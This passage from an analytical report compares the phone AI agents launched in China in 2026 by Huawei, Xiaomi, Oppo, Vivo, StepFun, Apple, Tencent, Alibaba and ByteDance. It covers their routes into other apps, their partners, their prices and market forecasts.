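Small developers can also gain from phone agents, as the hiking app shows. A typical phone owner has 70 or 80 apps, uses about ten a day and doesn't open 62% of them in a given month, according to figures 爱范儿 cited in June. People may forget they have a hiking app, but an agent can find it when they ask where to walk on Sunday. That is new business for a small developer, whereas Taobao already has customers who open it every day.

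Xiaoyi can also phone a restaurant to book a table, or a pet salon to book a bath, and then summarise the call. This avoids the dispute over apps, because Tencent and Meituan can't block the calls. Any business that answers its phone can take a booking, but the process is slow and the person who answers has to be willing to talk to software.

Huawei was still adding to HarmonyOS 7 in mid-November. It planned to put Xiaoyi permanently at the bottom of the home screen, starting with the Mate 90 series and the Pura X View, as IT之家's *HarmonyOS 7小艺AI快捷栏适配效果公开* (2026) reported. Phones with at least 12 GB of memory were to follow.

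### Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo

Xiaomi already had an assistant that could operate most major apps when the first Doubao phone came out. WeChat was the most important app it could not operate, and Tencent plans to give Xiaomi access through A2A.

Oppo used Alibaba's Qwen models to let its assistant, Xiaobu, understand images as well as text, 吕 reported in September. This fits what Oppo's Jiang Yuchen had said about the company designing its own assistant while taking models from others. Buying a model from Alibaba doesn't automatically give Oppo access to Alibaba's shops, so Taobao still has to agree before Xiaobu can order a jacket it recognizes in a picture.

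Vivo developed a camera agent with the chip company MediaTek. It runs on the phone and needs no other company's permission as long as it stays within the camera. Wang quotes Zhou Wei, the Vivo vice-president who expects most big apps to adopt MCP or A2A, on why a phone maker might start there. Zhou says a maker can freely adjust its own functions, such as the brightness or the Wi-Fi, but once a task crosses into another company's app, the two companies have to discuss the app's security rules.

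Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi announced less ambitious agents than Honor or Huawei did, at least in the reports from that autumn. They also had less reason to hurry, because their new flagships would sell mainly as phones. *一百天后，阶跃智能体手机还是只发布了「一半」* (唐辰同学, 2026) gives starting prices of 4,999 yuan for Oppo's Find X10, 5,499 for Vivo's X500 and 5,999 for Xiaomi's 18 Pro. Huawei's Mate 90 also started at 5,999 yuan. Nubia was asking the same price as Huawei and Xiaomi, so a buyer had to want Doubao enough to give up a better-known brand.

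### StepFun's STEPX Neo

StepFun had sold models to Honor and Oppo partly because phone makers didn't fear it as a competitor. In July 2026 it launched a phone brand, STEPX, and on 16 October it began selling the STEPX Neo for 3,999 yuan, 2,000 yuan less than the cheapest Doubao phone before subsidy.

The STEPX Neo runs StepFun's own system, Step AOS, with an agent named Amoo. Simple tasks such as setting an alarm run on the phone. For tasks involving several apps, a cloud model makes the plan and the phone carries it out. The system supports MCP and A2A, according to 财经网's *STEPX首款大模型原生智能体手机STEPX Neo正式发布* (2026), a company press release.

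Buyers also get 10 billion tokens of model use a month for a year. If each on-screen step of a task used 5,000 tokens, the allowance would cover two million steps a month, or about 46 a minute around the clock. That is far more than an owner needs for everyday tasks like ordering lunch. The allowance makes more sense for people who build their own apps and agents with the phone's included programming tool, and StepFun is aiming this first version at them.

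StepFun claims nearly 100 partner companies and products, including Alipay, Tencent, Ctrip, Didi, Amap, Meituan and ByteDance's own video editor, Jianying (凤凰网's *阶跃终端首款智能体手机STEPX Neo开售* (2026)). Alipay, Didi, Amap and Meituan all refused Doubao. With the owner's permission, Amoo can pass requests to Alipay's assistant, which covers most everyday services on the phone.

The first three Tencent products to work with Amoo were WorkBuddy (an AI agent for office work), the business messenger WeCom and a reading app. All three refused Doubao. StepFun announced WorkBuddy as a partner on 13 October, and WorkBuddy appeared on ByteDance's refusal list the next day.

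These decisions are consistent with each other, since SAEP covers only screen automation and StepFun's partners can offer Amoo an interface that they control. But they suggest that these companies don't consider phone agents too dangerous to work with. StepFun is also a small company with no shopping app, social network or food delivery business, so Meituan and Tencent lose very little by helping it.

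The list of partners may be less extensive than it sounds, because "nearly 100" counts companies and products together, and the Tencent functions that StepFun names do not include WeChat messages. 唐辰同学 wrote in July that StepFun had launched only half a product, with a concept and a framework but nothing yet that people could use on a large scale. The critic still thought so after the October launch.

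### Apple

Apple released its new Siri in mid-September, but iPhone owners in China couldn't use it, 钛媒体 reported on 18 September. Apple Intelligence, the AI system behind it, had been on the Chinese regulator's list of registered AI services for phones since July, so registration alone wasn't enough to make the new Siri available. Apple could add it through a software update, so the September report doesn't show whether it was still unavailable in December.

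钛媒体 concluded that Doubao had reached this position before Apple. It did get there first, but its lead could be short-lived. As 常远 points out, Apple decides which AI gets into the iPhone, what permissions it has and which system functions it can use. Apple doesn't need a partner like ZTE to grant access, and it could offer an agent on iPhones that people already own. It would still need Tencent and Alibaba to let the agent work inside their apps.

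### The app owners' own agents

Tencent and Alibaba don't make phones, but they own the services that phone agents are meant to use. Both began building agents on those services well before October.

**Tencent.** In June, WeChat invited developers to open their mini-programs, the small apps that run inside WeChat, to AI. A developer can either authorise the AI to use an existing mini-program or write a special interface for it. The first testers included JD.com, Meituan, KFC, Didi and Ctrip, according to 符小茵. A user could then ask WeChat's AI for dinner, and it would use Meituan without the user having to search through restaurants.

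Tencent's assistant, Xiaowei, runs entirely inside WeChat, so it doesn't need the Android permission INJECT_EVENTS or a phone maker's cooperation. In September it was in a wider but still limited test, in which users could type or speak to send messages, make calls and start mini-programs.

Meituan's part in the test is hard to reconcile with the theory that apps refuse agents mainly to protect their advertising, because an order through Tencent's AI also skips the adverts. Perhaps Meituan accepts this because it can design the interface and choose what to offer, or because it can't risk being missing from WeChat if a competitor is there. ByteDance is also a more direct threat than Tencent, because Douyin sells restaurant deals itself.

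**Alibaba.** On 15 January 2026, Alibaba connected its Qwen app to Taobao, Taobao's delivery service, Alipay and the travel agency Fliggy. 钛媒体 also lists the map app Amap. Qwen can handle a meal order, a purchase or a flight booking through to payment, which the user confirms. Alibaba could arrange most of this within its own group, so Qwen started with a shop, payment system and delivery service, which Doubao still lacked nine months later.

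Qwen is weaker with services that Alibaba doesn't own. In June Alibaba began connecting outside brands to Qwen, including Luckin and KFC. On 13 October it announced Qwen Go, a personal agent that is meant to claim compensation for delayed flights, get refunds when a price on Taobao falls, compare products and arrange car maintenance. People could apply to try it, and some testers had shown successful claims, but Alibaba hadn't opened these functions to everyone.

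Qwen Go would act for customers against sellers, and in Taobao refund claims those sellers could be Alibaba's own merchants. It is unclear how hard it would press such claims. Claims against airlines would involve companies outside Alibaba, which could refuse its agent for the same reasons Air China refused Doubao in October. 符小茵 similarly argues that the platforms in the strongest position now may later have to ask others for access.

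**ByteDance.** The team behind Doubao Phone Assistant was reportedly also developing a separate personal assistant app, provisionally named Xiaodou and previously known as "Spell". The app was still in internal testing on 30 September, and its name and functions could change before release, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026).

A separate app could reach people who will never buy a Nubia phone. But on Android it wouldn't have the system-level permission to tap in other apps. It would have to use the weaker accessibility services, work on a computer in the cloud, or rely on interfaces that other companies provide. Neither ByteDance nor the report specifies which. The last option would require ByteDance to ask Tencent and Alibaba for permission again.

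### The agents side by side

| Maker and agent | Route to apps | Partners | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance: Doubao Phone Assistant | MCP, ByteDance's own interfaces, simulated taps under SAEP | ZTE, Caocao | On sale since 16 September |
| Honor: YOYO | MCP, Skills, A2A, simulated taps | Tencent for WeChat, Alibaba for models; network with Doubao, Gemini and Lingxi announced | MagicOS 11 launched 15 September |
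| Huawei: Xiaoyi | A2A, Skills, telephone calls | Taobao's delivery service, 两步路; WeChat in preparation in June | HarmonyOS 7 launched 7 September |
| Xiaomi: its own assistant | Operated most major apps in 2025; A2A for WeChat | Tencent | In use; WeChat in preparation in June |
| Oppo: Xiaobu | A2A for WeChat | Alibaba for models, Tencent | In use; WeChat in preparation in June |
| Vivo: camera agent and phone assistant | Camera functions on the phone; A2A for WeChat | MediaTek, Tencent | Camera agent announced by September; WeChat in preparation in June |
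| StepFun: Amoo | MCP, A2A, Skills | Alipay, Ctrip, Didi, Amap, Meituan, three Tencent products | First version on sale since 16 October |
| Apple: new Siri | System functions that Apple controls | None in China yet | Not usable in China in September |
| Tencent: Xiaowei | WeChat's own functions and mini-programs | JD.com, Meituan, KFC, Didi and Ctrip tested the opening of mini-programs | Limited test in September |
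| Alibaba: Qwen | Alibaba's own services, connected outside brands | Taobao, Alipay, Amap, Fliggy, Luckin, KFC | In use since January; Qwen Go in trial from October |
| ByteDance: Xiaodou | Not announced | Not announced | Internal testing in September |

### How small the launch was

IDC expected phone shipments in China to fall 2.2% in 2026, to 278 million, 券商中国 reported. The roughly 200,000 planned NaviX Ultras would be about 0.07% of that total.

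IDC also expected 147 million of the 278 million, or 53%, to be "AI phones". Its 2024 definition of a generative-AI smartphone is based on the chip, so this is not a forecast for agents. The part of the processor that runs AI models must manage at least 30 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers, enough to run such models on the phone itself.

If the forecast uses that definition, it counts any phone that ships with a fast enough chip, even if the owner uses AI only to edit photos. It doesn't count a cheaper phone whose agent runs entirely in the cloud. The share also rises when people buy more expensive phones, and IDC expected the low end of the market to shrink as component prices rose.

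A useful measure of agent phones would be how many people each month have the agent complete a task in another company's app, but no phone maker seems to publish that number. Honor has 160 million YOYO users, 800 times the planned supply of NaviX Ultras, but that figure includes people who only see YOYO's suggestions.

### Who set the direction

The state-run newspaper Global Times said in a headline that ByteDance's launch put system-level agents "in focus" in China's smartphone race. The two analysts interviewed for the article only partly supported this claim.

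Liu Dingding argued that specifications and benchmark scores matter less as smartphones mature, and that AI can set a phone apart by letting it do more for its owner. This is a good argument for agents in general, but Liu judged assistants by whether they get things done, and the Doubao phone couldn't order from Taobao on launch day.

Ma Jihua didn't think Doubao was enough to reshape the industry and regarded the current assistants as transitional. Ma thought the turning point would come when AI phones allowed things that would be difficult or impossible without AI. In June, Ma had also called the alternative, A2A, transitional, describing it as a compromise between phone makers and internet companies. In the long run, Ma expected AI to take over the phone's apps, with the user dealing only with the AI. That is closer to what ByteDance attempted in 2025 than to what Tencent offered Honor.

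The dates also suggest that the September launch had little influence. Alibaba had connected Qwen to its services in January, and Honor released an agent called YOYO Claw in April (IT之家's *荣耀MagicOS 11爆料* (2026)). In June, Honor published its plan for an agent-based operating system, Huawei showed HarmonyOS 7 and Tencent opened WeChat. StepFun showed its phone in July. On 27 August, 36氪's *AI手机的下一步，为什么要从操作系统开始？* (2026) described system-level AI as the common direction of device makers. 第一财经's *荣耀将落地系统级Agent，AI助手可执行上百步任务* (2026) reported Honor's 100-step agent six days before ByteDance released the consumer version.

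Some of this work is older than the first Doubao phone. Honor's CEO, Li Jian, dates the company's cross-app agent to MagicOS 9 and its automatic execution to MagicOS 10, both released before December 2025 (凤凰网's *荣耀CEO李健：荣耀把AI探索的无人区走成主干道* (2026)). Li was promoting a product and called nearly every step a first, but Honor clearly didn't get the idea of a phone agent from ByteDance.

The preview phone of December 2025 probably had more influence than its successor. It showed a large audience what an agent could do in WeChat and Taobao, and drew attention to the question of permission. Six months later Tencent had a permitted route for phone makers. The timing doesn't prove that the phone led to this, and 爱范儿 gives more credit to OpenClaw, an agent whose sudden popularity made this way of connecting AI to devices mainstream. The names of Honor's YOYO Claw and Huawei's Xiaoyi Claw support that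 view.
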